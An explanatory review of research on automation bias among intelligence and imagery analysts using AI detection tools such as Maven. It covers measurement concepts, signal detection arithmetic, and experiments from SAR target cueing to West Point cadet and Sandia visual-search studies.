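# Automation bias among intelligence and imagery analysts: the evidence

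## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists first described it among pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have since studied it in hospitals, cars and military units. It matters to intelligence analysts because software now marks vehicles and ships on satellite images, often before anyone has looked at them.

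An analyst who relies too heavily on such software can make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output, as when the software labels a fuel truck as a missile launcher and the analyst reports a launcher. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a real launcher stands in an unmarked corner of the image and nobody looks there. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, which is rejecting correct machine advice.

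### What analysts receive from machines

Most public information concerns the United States, especially Maven, a program the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply AI to drone video and later to other imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery for the US military and government, produces Maven's image-recognition software. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence) describes tools that detect, identify and characterize objects in imagery and video. A related product, Maven Smart System, puts those detections on a shared map with other intelligence. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, yellow boxes appear around possible targets in a live video feed, and people review the labels. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could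 carry out a strike. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, answer typed questions and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Some intelligence products reach their readers without passing through an analyst. By June 2025, NGA had begun to label such products "machine-generated GEOINT" and to note whether a machine had interpreted the image or only distributed the result, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands': NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI-generated written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

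NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to the agency's director at the time (Breaking Defense, 2025). By March 2026 it had more than 30,000, according to the deputy director, who told a House subcommittee that the program produced millions of detections and took in more than 40 military tools (Markham, 2026). CSIS gives a much higher figure for Maven Smart System, roughly 80,000, but extrapolated it from a claim by the contractor Palantir that the user base doubles every six months. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that NATO was installing the same system across the alliance in March 2026. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that by September the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems in the US military.

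User counts measure access to Maven but provide little evidence of how much analysts depend on it. NGA has a little over 15,000 geospatial specialists, so at least about half of Maven's users must work elsewhere, and many of them may never have trained as imagery analysts. Markham also told the subcommittee that automated tools accomplish about 30 percent of basic analytic work, but did not explain how the agency arrived at the figure. In *Sensing the Threat*, which uses information current to January 2026, Pierson, a former NGA director for analysis, describes analysts who still scan images and assess change by hand, while computer vision seldom gets beyond pilots and narrow missions. Pierson is arguing for faster adoption and has reason to stress the gap, and NGA has reason to stress progress when it testifies before Congress. The two accounts are still compatible, because people would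 do most of the basic work even if automated tools accomplished 30 percent of it.

That share will probably shrink. Bredenkamp (2026), NGA's director, told Congress in April that analysts already use automatic detection to triage imagery, and that the volume of data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. In May the agency was finishing a plan to become an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). *Mission Focus*, published by the US industry foundation USGIF, reports that NGA program manager Gina Hurtado told a July 2026 event that models generate far more detections than analysts can validate. Hurtado proposed that a second model check the first, and that people review only the higher-confidence outputs. Analysts would then not see any real target that the models had scored low.

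### From the cockpit to a general concept

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Airlines and regulators had brought computers into the cockpit to reduce human error, and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, wanted to know whether the computers also caused new kinds of error. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others, an automated checklist instructed pilots with an engine on fire to shut down the healthy engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots complied, while 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

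*Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines automation bias as the omission and commission errors that people make when they use automated prompts as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as a pilot relying on an alert instead of checking the instruments. This definition is still the usual starting point. The researchers put pilots of computerized aircraft through simulated flights that contained opportunities for both kinds of error.

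People also miss things without computers, so it was unclear whether an aid caused the omissions. Skitka tested this with 80 undergraduates in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies. Each student completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

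Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet they did better overall, with an average of 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68. On Skitka's totals, the aid added about eleven correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and led to about six fewer on the other twelve. A machine can therefore cause automation bias even when it improves average performance.

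The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed about 81%. They followed the aid even though they underrated it, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much they trust a system. Because the participants were students in a part-task simulation, the result is best read as a demonstration that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its size among professionals.

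Later writers have disagreed about the psychological cause of automation bias. Mosier and Skitka attribute it to saving effort, while others attribute it to excessive trust in the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues build on this disagreement to distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without consulting evidence that was within reach, from strong automation bias, in which a person follows the machine despite knowing of contrary evidence. A rule that forces analysts to open the original image would help with the weak form but might do nothing for the strong one. To tell the two forms apart, researchers need to know what the person looked at as well as their final answer.

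*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses a broader definition, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and looks for causes in the user, the design of the interface, and the organization's training and rules. Jovchevski and colleagues would exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, because a person who had no time to check cannot have chosen not to. That exclusion makes sense for assigning blame, but it makes less sense for estimating how many wrong detections will end up in intelligence reports, because an unchecked error gets through whether or not the analyst had time to check it.

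### Following and rejecting, right and wrong

There are four possible outcomes when a person responds to a machine's output. Leaving a scene unmarked also counts as advice that it holds nothing of interest, so the table covers missing flags as well as flags.

| | Person follows the machine | Person rejects the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | Correct acceptance | Algorithm aversion |
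| **Machine is wrong** | Commission error (false flag or wrong label) or omission error (missing flag) | Correct override |

The labels describe outcomes, and a single outcome proves little about the person. An analyst who rejects one correct detection may have misread a blurred image. Research on algorithm aversion concerns a more systematic pattern. Jovchevski and colleagues point to cases in which people who have seen an algorithm err then discount it, even though it outperforms human judgment. This can do as much harm as excessive trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, and the crew rejected the identification.

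The two right-hand cells of the table also show why a remedy can seem to work when it doesn't. If a warning makes analysts reject more of the aid's advice, whether correct or not, commission errors fall but algorithm aversion rises. The warning will then look like an improvement in a study that reports only commission errors.

### Why agreement is not bias

A high rate of agreement with the machine does not by itself show that analysts depend on it, because a good detector and a good analyst would usually agree about the same images. Agreement is a tempting measure because software logs record it automatically.

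Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 950 right. Analyst A checks every label and judges them all correctly, accepting the 950 right ones and rejecting the 50 wrong ones. Analyst B is careless and accepts 920 of the right labels and 30 of the wrong ones, which is also 950 in total. Both analysts agree with the classifier 95% of the time, but B accepts 60% of the wrong labels while A accepts none.

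That last figure is the wrong-advice acceptance rate, the share of incorrect machine outputs that a person adopts. It separates A from B where agreement could not, but working units can rarely measure it. Somebody has to know which outputs were wrong, and in intelligence work analysts may never learn what a vehicle under a net really was. There also have to be enough wrong outputs to count. Skitka's students had six chances to follow a wrong instruction, so each error moved an individual's rate by 17 percentage points. An accurate system gives few such chances unless the experimenter plants them.

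An error counts as automation bias only if the person could also have found the mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as part of the concept. When no contrary evidence is available, they consider following a wrong output an error but not a sign of bias. Skitka met this condition by making the gauges infallible and telling the students so. The condition is harder to meet with imagery. Pierson notes that targeting may require an analyst to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90. If the image is too coarse to show the difference, an analyst who accepts the wrong label has not ignored contrary evidence.

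Even then the rate overestimates the machine's influence, because people and machines often make the same mistakes. A decoy built to look like a launcher may fool both. Alberdi et al. (2009), who reviewed errors in the use of computer support, object to the term "over-reliance" for a similar reason. They argue that it presumes a cause when diverse mechanisms can produce the same error, and that it can lead to remedies, such as training, that do not address all of them. Researchers can isolate the machine's influence in two ways. They can give the same cases to a second group that works without the aid, as Skitka did for omission errors. Or they can ask for a judgment first, then show the advice and see who changes their mind, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did in a target-identification task with West Point cadets. The second method shows directly that the advice moved a person from a right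 answer to a wrong one. But it may understate the problem, because it makes everyone examine the case before the advice arrives, which an analyst whose screen opens with the yellow boxes already in place does not have to do.

### Separating skill from readiness to report

A machine can change how well people tell targets from other objects, or merely how willing they are to say "target". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It starts from a pair of rates. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of scenes without a target in which the observer reports one anyway. From these come sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the criterion, c:

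d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%, and −0.84 for 20% and −1.28 for 10%. An observer who guesses has a d′ of 0, and a larger d′ means better discrimination. The value of c is positive for an observer who needs a lot of evidence before reporting a target and negative for one who reports targets readily.

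An analyst working alone might find 80% of the launchers in a set of images, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Then d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. With a detector switched on, the same analyst finds 90% of the launchers, but the false-alarm rate rises to 20%. Now d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12, and c = −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. Discrimination (d′) is unchanged, and the lower c shows that the analyst has become readier to say "launcher". The analyst could have got the same extra hits without the software by accepting weaker evidence.

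A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers with few targets have to adjust their data before computing these measures. Averaging over all images can also hide automation bias. An analyst may trust flagged scenes too readily and pay too little attention to unflagged ones, and the two shifts can cancel out in a single c. Computing the measures separately for flagged and unflagged scenes avoids this problem.

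### What a low base rate does

Unlike d′ and c, the value of a flag depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that really contain a target. The base rate can be very low in wide-area searches.

In an invented set of 1,000 satellite scenes, 50 hold a missile launcher, a base rate of 5%. A detector finds 90% of the launchers (45) and falsely flags 10% of the other 950 scenes (95). Its d′ is 2.56, higher than that of the analyst above.

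| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of 140 flags, 45 are right, or 32%. Two flags in three are false, although the detector is right about nine scenes in ten.

A person who accepts every flag and checks nothing else reports 140 launchers, of which 95 do not exist, and misses 5 that do. That makes 95 commission errors, 5 omission errors and a wrong-advice acceptance rate of 100%. Accuracy alone is a nearly useless measure when targets are rare. This person is still 90% accurate, since 900 of the 1,000 scenes are classified correctly, and someone who wrote "no launcher" for every scene without looking would score 95%.

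If the analyst has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and makes mistakes unrelated to the detector's, reviewing the flags confirms 36 of the 45 real launchers and about 10 of the 95 false ones. The review removes about 85 false reports, but it also rejects 9 launchers that the detector had found. It cannot recover the 5 launchers in unflagged images, because the analyst never opens those images. Finding them would mean searching all 860 unflagged images, of which one in 172 contains a launcher.

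The share of the same detector's flags that are right would depend on how common launchers were in the images. If half of the 1,000 scenes held launchers, it would raise 500 flags, of which 450 (90%) would be right. If only 5 scenes did, it would raise about 104 flags, of which 4 or 5 would be right. An analyst who learned to trust the flags on the first set would trust them far too much on the second. An experiment in which targets are common can therefore teach participants to trust a detector more than they should in the field.

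Signal detection theory can also be used to calculate how much attention the unflagged scenes deserve. If missing a launcher is no worse than making a false report, the best criterion for the analyst, given odds of 855 to 5 against a launcher, is c = ln(855/5) ÷ 2.12, or about 2.4. This criterion is so cautious that the analyst would catch only about 9% of the unflagged launchers, less than one of the five. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false report, the best criterion drops to about 0.25, and the analyst should find about four of the five launchers while raising about 80 false alarms. Skipping the unflagged scenes loses almost nothing in the first case but is a serious mistake in the second, so an omission can be counted as bias only after stating how bad a miss is relative to a false report.

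## Accepting wrong detections and identifications

### Cue boxes on radar images

After the 1991 Gulf War there was no evidence that US forces had destroyed any Iraqi mobile Scud launchers, even though much of the terrain was open. The US Air Force began working on software that would mark possible launchers on radar images for a crew to check. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (1997), See, Davis and Kuperman tested whether such marks, or cues, helped people find a launcher.

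Their images came from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud. An F-15 collected them over a Florida air base in 1995. Every image contained the same three vehicles: a real Scud launcher, a German truck of similar size and layout, and a communications van. The participants were twelve volunteers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. None had operational experience with radar, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with SAR images. The volunteers had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

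Each volunteer saw 180 images with four cue boxes and the same 180 without any. A detection algorithm had placed the boxes on the four spots that stood out most from their surroundings. In 60 images, all four boxes missed the vehicles and fell on ground or vegetation. In another 60, two boxes covered the launcher and the truck, and in the remaining 60, three boxes covered all three vehicles. The volunteers could click anywhere, inside a box or not, and could switch the boxes off.

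On average, volunteers located 79% of the launchers both with and without the boxes. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.8 and correct answers took about five and a half seconds in both conditions, but mean confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 with the boxes.

See and colleagues used three kinds of terrain. The percentages of launchers that the volunteers located were:

| | Open ground | Road beside a treeline | Scattered pines and scrub | All terrain |
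|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No boxes, all images** | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| **Boxes, all images** | 94 | 83 | 62 | 79 |
| Boxes missed every vehicle | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Boxes on launcher and truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

### Did the false boxes do the harm?

There is only weak evidence that entirely false cues leave people worse off than no aid at all. If they did, it would be a clear case of commission error. When the boxes missed every vehicle, accuracy was 71%, against 79% with no boxes. See and colleagues concluded that such cues are worse than no aid, and See, Davis and Kuperman (1998) repeated this in a conference paper, *Aided and unaided operator performance with synthetic aperture radar imagery*.

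The 71% and the 79% are hard to compare because the first comes from 60 images and the second from all 180. The 60 images were given false boxes because the algorithm had ranked none of the three vehicles in them among the four most conspicuous spots, rather than at random. Vehicles that the algorithm ranks low may also be hard for people to spot, so these images may have been harder with or without boxes. The volunteers also saw the same 60 images without boxes, so See and colleagues had the data for a fair comparison, but they report unaided accuracy only for each terrain as a whole.

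Those terrain averages are evidence against the harm claim. Within each terrain, accuracy with and without boxes differs by at most three points, as one would expect if the boxes had little effect and the images varied in difficulty. The false boxes could have done serious harm only if the correct boxes did almost exactly enough good to cancel it in each of the three terrains.

The results were even odder on open ground, where volunteers found every launcher when all the boxes were false but only 86% when the boxes covered all three vehicles. If the images were equally hard, false cues would have helped and accurate ones would have hurt. The boxes might still account for the results. A false box on bare sand is easy to dismiss, and a box on the truck may have drawn people away from the launcher beside it. Boxes on all three vehicles may also have helped among the pines, because the briefing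 had told volunteers to look for three bright spots close together. But differences between the images explain the same pattern with fewer assumptions.

Later work by the same laboratory makes that explanation more plausible. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) reports a study in which ten operators looked for a launcher in 1,560 simulated radar images without machine cues. Sensitivity fell in heavy clutter, and also when the launcher was head-on or tail-on instead of side-on. The 1995 flights had approached the vehicles from a range of angles, so the images with false boxes could easily have contained more of the difficult views. The 180 trials in each half of the earlier experiment came from only 87 radar images, eleven of which were also shown as mirror images, so volunteers must have seen some scenes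 more than once. A few difficult scenes could have lowered the result in a whole cell of the table.

Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, later argued that a test of such software must separate its effect from everything else that affects how well people read images. The simplest way for See and colleagues to do this would have been to report both accuracies for the same 60 images. Even then, their results would not have shown how often people accepted wrong advice, because they scored each click only as right or wrong. They did not separate wrong clicks inside a false box from wrong clicks elsewhere, and only clicks inside a box could have come from following the software.

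Some evidence also suggests that the volunteers did not simply accept false boxes. Among the scattered pines, correct answers took an average of 14.5 seconds when every box was false, compared with 8.6 seconds without boxes, and confidence was low, at 2.5. People who had accepted a box would have answered quickly and confidently. Again, though, harder images would also make people slower and less confident.

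The rise in confidence is better evidence, because it comes from the same people looking at the same images. It was largest in the hardest terrain, the pines, where mean confidence went from 3.1 without boxes to 3.8 with them, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. See and colleagues treat this as a benefit because they prefer a confident operator to an equally accurate one who doubts their own ability. That seems wrong for intelligence work, where someone else has to decide how much weight a report deserves. If the boxes take an analyst from unsure to fairly sure without making them right more often, the analyst's confidence becomes a worse guide to their reliability.

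When the vehicles were among the pines, volunteers were right 53% of the time if boxes marked the launcher and the truck, and 51% of the time if the boxes missed every vehicle. Their confidence was 4.3 when the vehicles were marked and 2.5 when they were missed. The comparison is less secure because the images were different, but it suggests that boxes on real vehicles can make people feel they have found the launcher when they are wrong nearly half the time.

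Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) used a sounder design and tested people much closer to the job, twelve expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The analysts marked every target they could find in scenes that held 10 to 18 objects, some of them distractors. Software had marked some objects in advance, and 80%, 50% or 33% of its marks were correct, depending on the block of trials. The lowest figure is close to the 32% in the invented wide-area search above. According to *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition*, the summary of the study, the researchers paired each of these blocks with a similar one without marks to isolate the software's effect. They advised developers to give analysts valid figures for the system's reliability.

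### What earlier tests found

See and colleagues had expected the boxes to help because most earlier tests had favored automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds or names military objects in sensor data. Their review of those tests, which go back to 1980, does not say who took part, and the sensors and software are long out of date. The tests are still useful as history because the experimenters varied how often the aid was wrong and observed how this affected the people using it.

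In target searches, the number of false alarms mattered most. Jauer and colleagues (1986) gave people SAR images with and without automatic cues. The probability of picking out the right target was 0.67 without cues. It rose to 0.93 when the software raised no false alarms and 0.90 when it raised one per image, but fell back to 0.67 with three per image. Fulkerson (1980) always cued the real target and added one, four or eight false cues. People were significantly faster and more accurate than without cues only when there was a single false one. They found more than four distracting, but also found it disconcerting to see too few.

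Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) found a similar limit by asking for opinions. In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, people watched simulated systems mark infrared images and rated each system's tactical value before they could compare the marks with the targets' real positions. The systems found between 30% and 90% of targets. Raters saw obvious value only in systems that found at least 70% and raised no more than about one false alarm per display, and even the best system scored no higher than about 60 out of 100. These ratings measure what people would want to use and don't show what would improve their accuracy.

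Aids that named objects could be wrong more often and still help. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) showed people infrared images of seven classes of ship, with a suggested class that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. People named more ships correctly with the suggestion than without it, even at 50%. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the task with limits on viewing time, and only the 70% and 90% aids gave a significant improvement. Adams (1991), also using ships, found the largest gain when the aid was accurate and the image was badly distorted.

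An aid that is right half the time can help with seven classes because a blind guess would be right only one time in seven. The person also has a single object in view and a single suggestion to check against it. In a search, every false cue sends the eye to another patch of ground, and the checking adds up. Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) seem at first to contradict this. Their software marked 90% of the targets in a simulated scene and, in its less accurate version, 40% of the other objects as well, yet it always improved detection. But the scenes held only seven to ten objects, about half of them targets. Forty percent of the rest comes to one or two false marks per scene, which is still below the three at which Jauer and colleagues saw the benefit vanish. (Some versions of this software also displayed a confidence rating.)

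See and colleagues gave the same explanation for their result. Their algorithm boxed the launcher in 67% of images and added three or four false alarms to each, so judging by the earlier evidence, it was not good enough to help.

All these results average over right and wrong advice. Skitka's experiment with students showed that such an average can improve even while people follow most of the wrong instructions. To measure how often people accept a wrong identification, researchers have to look separately at the trials in which the advice was wrong.

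### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, designed a task that allows this. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

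Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The last five test rounds were harder, with features partly or wholly hidden.

In each test round, the participant gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from a "team member", and could then keep or change the answer. The survey described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The researchers randomized these descriptions and whether the recommendation was correct. Of the nine possible conditions, four had correct advice, four had incorrect advice and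 one had none.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they deferred to the AI depended on their background in AI, measured as an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and balanced reliance among those who know a lot.

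Switching is a poor measure of automation bias, however, because the curve combines switches from right to wrong answers with switches from wrong to right, which are good uses of the aid. A supplementary analysis provides a better measure by separating the two for participants who had done poorly in practice. The share of their switches that went from wrong to right, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most.

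Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. Participants' own skill mattered more, as those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Few participants were good at the task. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%.

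### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory course on international relations and offered a very small amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

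They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, a distinguishing feature could be completely hidden, so a participant who followed wrong advice might have had no way to detect the mistake. This restriction meets the condition from the previous section that evidence against the machine must be available.

| | Cadets | Matched public sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
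| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last percentages measure different things, so they don't conflict. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds counted, which, judging by the totals, include those in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. About half the advice was wrong, so the cadets would have received wrong advice in about 258 rounds. Their 20 errors are 7.8% of those rounds. The same calculation for the public gives 18.0%.

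The estimates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public come from a regression on 870 rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. They are a much better guide to how often people accepted wrong advice. The range of uncertainty is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The cadets' result is based on very few errors.

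Even these figures probably understate the AI's influence. Participants whose first answer was already the same wrong answer the AI gave could not switch to it, so they were not counted as following the AI. This happens more often to people who are worse at the task. The public had lower practice scores and so probably had fewer chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The real difference between the groups may therefore be larger than the regression estimate.

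The 45% is harder to accept at face value. If about half of the 516 rounds contained correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice in almost nine out of ten such rounds. But they had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly on their own, so in most rounds with correct advice they must already have agreed with it and had no reason to switch. The 229 almost certainly include many of these rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias and equally common in both groups, but the counts support neither conclusion.

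It is also unclear how much the adviser being a machine contributed to the errors. Neither the cadets nor the matched public sample switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested", whereas the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but it did not help the cadets in the experiment, because both advisers were wrong equally often.

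### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, made the cadets less likely to follow bad advice, though they say they cannot prove it. At least three other explanations are possible.

The most obvious explanation for the cadets following wrong advice less often is that they were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the matched public sample got 52%. Someone who can see that the wing tip matches the enemy silhouette has a reason to reject an AI's "friendly" label, whereas someone who is guessing may reasonably switch. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower after the regression adjusted for practice scores. But those scores measure skill crudely, because one lucky guess in five rounds moves a score by 20 percentage points and the rounds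 had no time limit, so the adjustment removes only part of the effect of skill. Effort may also have mattered. A score of 52% on an untimed task with a printed guide suggests that many members of the public either misunderstood the instructions or were not trying very hard.

Timing could also explain the difference between the two groups. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after people had become much more used to AI and its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing an aircraft from its wings and tail does not depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is fair for the identification itself, but the experiment tests how people respond to an AI that contradicts them. Surveying a new public sample at the same time as the cadets would have removed the problem.

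West Point selects its students, so attendance was not randomly assigned either, and cadets expect to make decisions of this kind for a living. The cadets were 72% male and attended one American institution, while the public sample was 43% male and came from nine countries. The regression adjusts for sex but not for country. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. It is also unclear whether cadets are a good stand-in for working analysts.

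The regression also provides some evidence against the idea that learning about AI made the difference. Cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background, against 0.25 for the public. If that knowledge protected people, those with more of it should have followed wrong advice less often within each group too. But AI background had no detectable effect once the regression controlled for whether someone was a cadet or a member of the public.

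## Missing targets the machine did not flag

In the aircraft task, the cadets always had one aircraft in front of them to identify, but an analyst searching a satellite image has to find the objects first. A detector that marks only some of the objects changes where the analyst looks and when they stop searching.

### How a cue can cause an omission

Suppose an image shows two missile launchers at opposite ends of an airfield, and the software draws a box around only one of them. The analyst will probably look at the box first. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe, in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for a letter T among Ls, with and without boxes around the letters. They concluded that boxes steer attention but do not help people process what they see. A box on one launcher therefore does not help the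 analyst find the other, and may make it harder to find. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes a classic demonstration by the psychologist Michael Posner, in which a cue pointed to the right place 80% of the time. People did better when the cue was right and worse when the target was somewhere else.

Once the analyst has confirmed that the box contains a launcher, they may stop looking. This saves a lot of time. In a standard model of visual search, people inspect objects one by one until they find a target. The average time is:

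- a + tN/2 if there is a target and no cue
- a + tN if there is no target
- a + t if a cue points to the target

Here N is the number of objects, t is the time it takes to inspect one, and a is the time it takes to confirm the answer and respond. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, estimate t at about 0.4 seconds for a search among 48 objects. Excluding a, finding the target would take about 10 seconds without a cue and less than half a second with one. After finding the cued target, the analyst would need about 19 more seconds to rule out a second one, because that requires inspecting the other 47 objects.

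If the software draws no box, the analyst may assume the image is empty. Checking would again take the full 19 seconds and, with a good detector, would nearly always find nothing. Skipping the check is usually harmless, so analysts have little reason to stop until they miss a target.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on a machine's alarm. They use "reliance" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean not checking when there is no alarm. An analyst who reports whatever the machine draws a box around is highly compliant, and one who skips every image without a box is highly reliant. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

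In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) review earlier work and report that a detector's false alarms and misses each reduce both compliance and reliance, though false alarms reduce compliance more. If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses only reliance, so the evidence fits independence only in part. In one experiment the review describes, by Dixon and others, people did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a second system. When the aid was prone to misses, people relied on it less and watched the raw data themselves. When it was prone to false alarms, they had to check every alert, which slowed them down, and they made more errors even when the alerts were correct.

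Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A person who checks a false box can see that it is false, but learns of a miss only by finding the target without help or by hearing about it later. Analysts often don't hear about misses later, so they could go on relying on a detector that misses many targets.

### Sandia's letter searches

Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted to know how model errors would affect people who inspect images for nuclear safeguards. They ran five online experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each image showed ten letters on a cloudy gray background, and people had to say whether one of them was a T with a centered crossbar. The other letters had off-center crossbars. Each person saw 120 images, 72 of them with a centered T, and got no feedback.

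The researchers placed the boxes themselves instead of using a real model, and they matched the images so that an unmarked T was no harder to see than a marked one. This avoids the main problem with the Scud experiment, in which the images with false boxes may have been harder.

Without boxes, 37 people judged 80% of the images correctly and found about 74% of the Ts. In the second experiment, 208 people saw boxes that were right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of images. The boxes' errors were split equally among images with a box but no T, images with a T but no box, and images where the box marked another letter instead of the T.

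When the output was right, people were almost always right too (98.8% of the time with the least accurate model). They did much worse when the model missed a T. Matzen and colleagues give these figures for three of the six models:

| Model accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all images | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| On false boxes with no T present | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| On Ts in images with no box | 66% | 67% | 52% |
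| Number of Ts in images with no box | 12 | 8 | 4 |

When the model missed the T and boxed another letter instead, people's average accuracy was below 70%, whatever the model's overall accuracy. This figure overstates how often they found the T, because they only had to answer "present" or "absent". Someone who mistook the boxed letter for a T would have answered "present" and been scored as correct.

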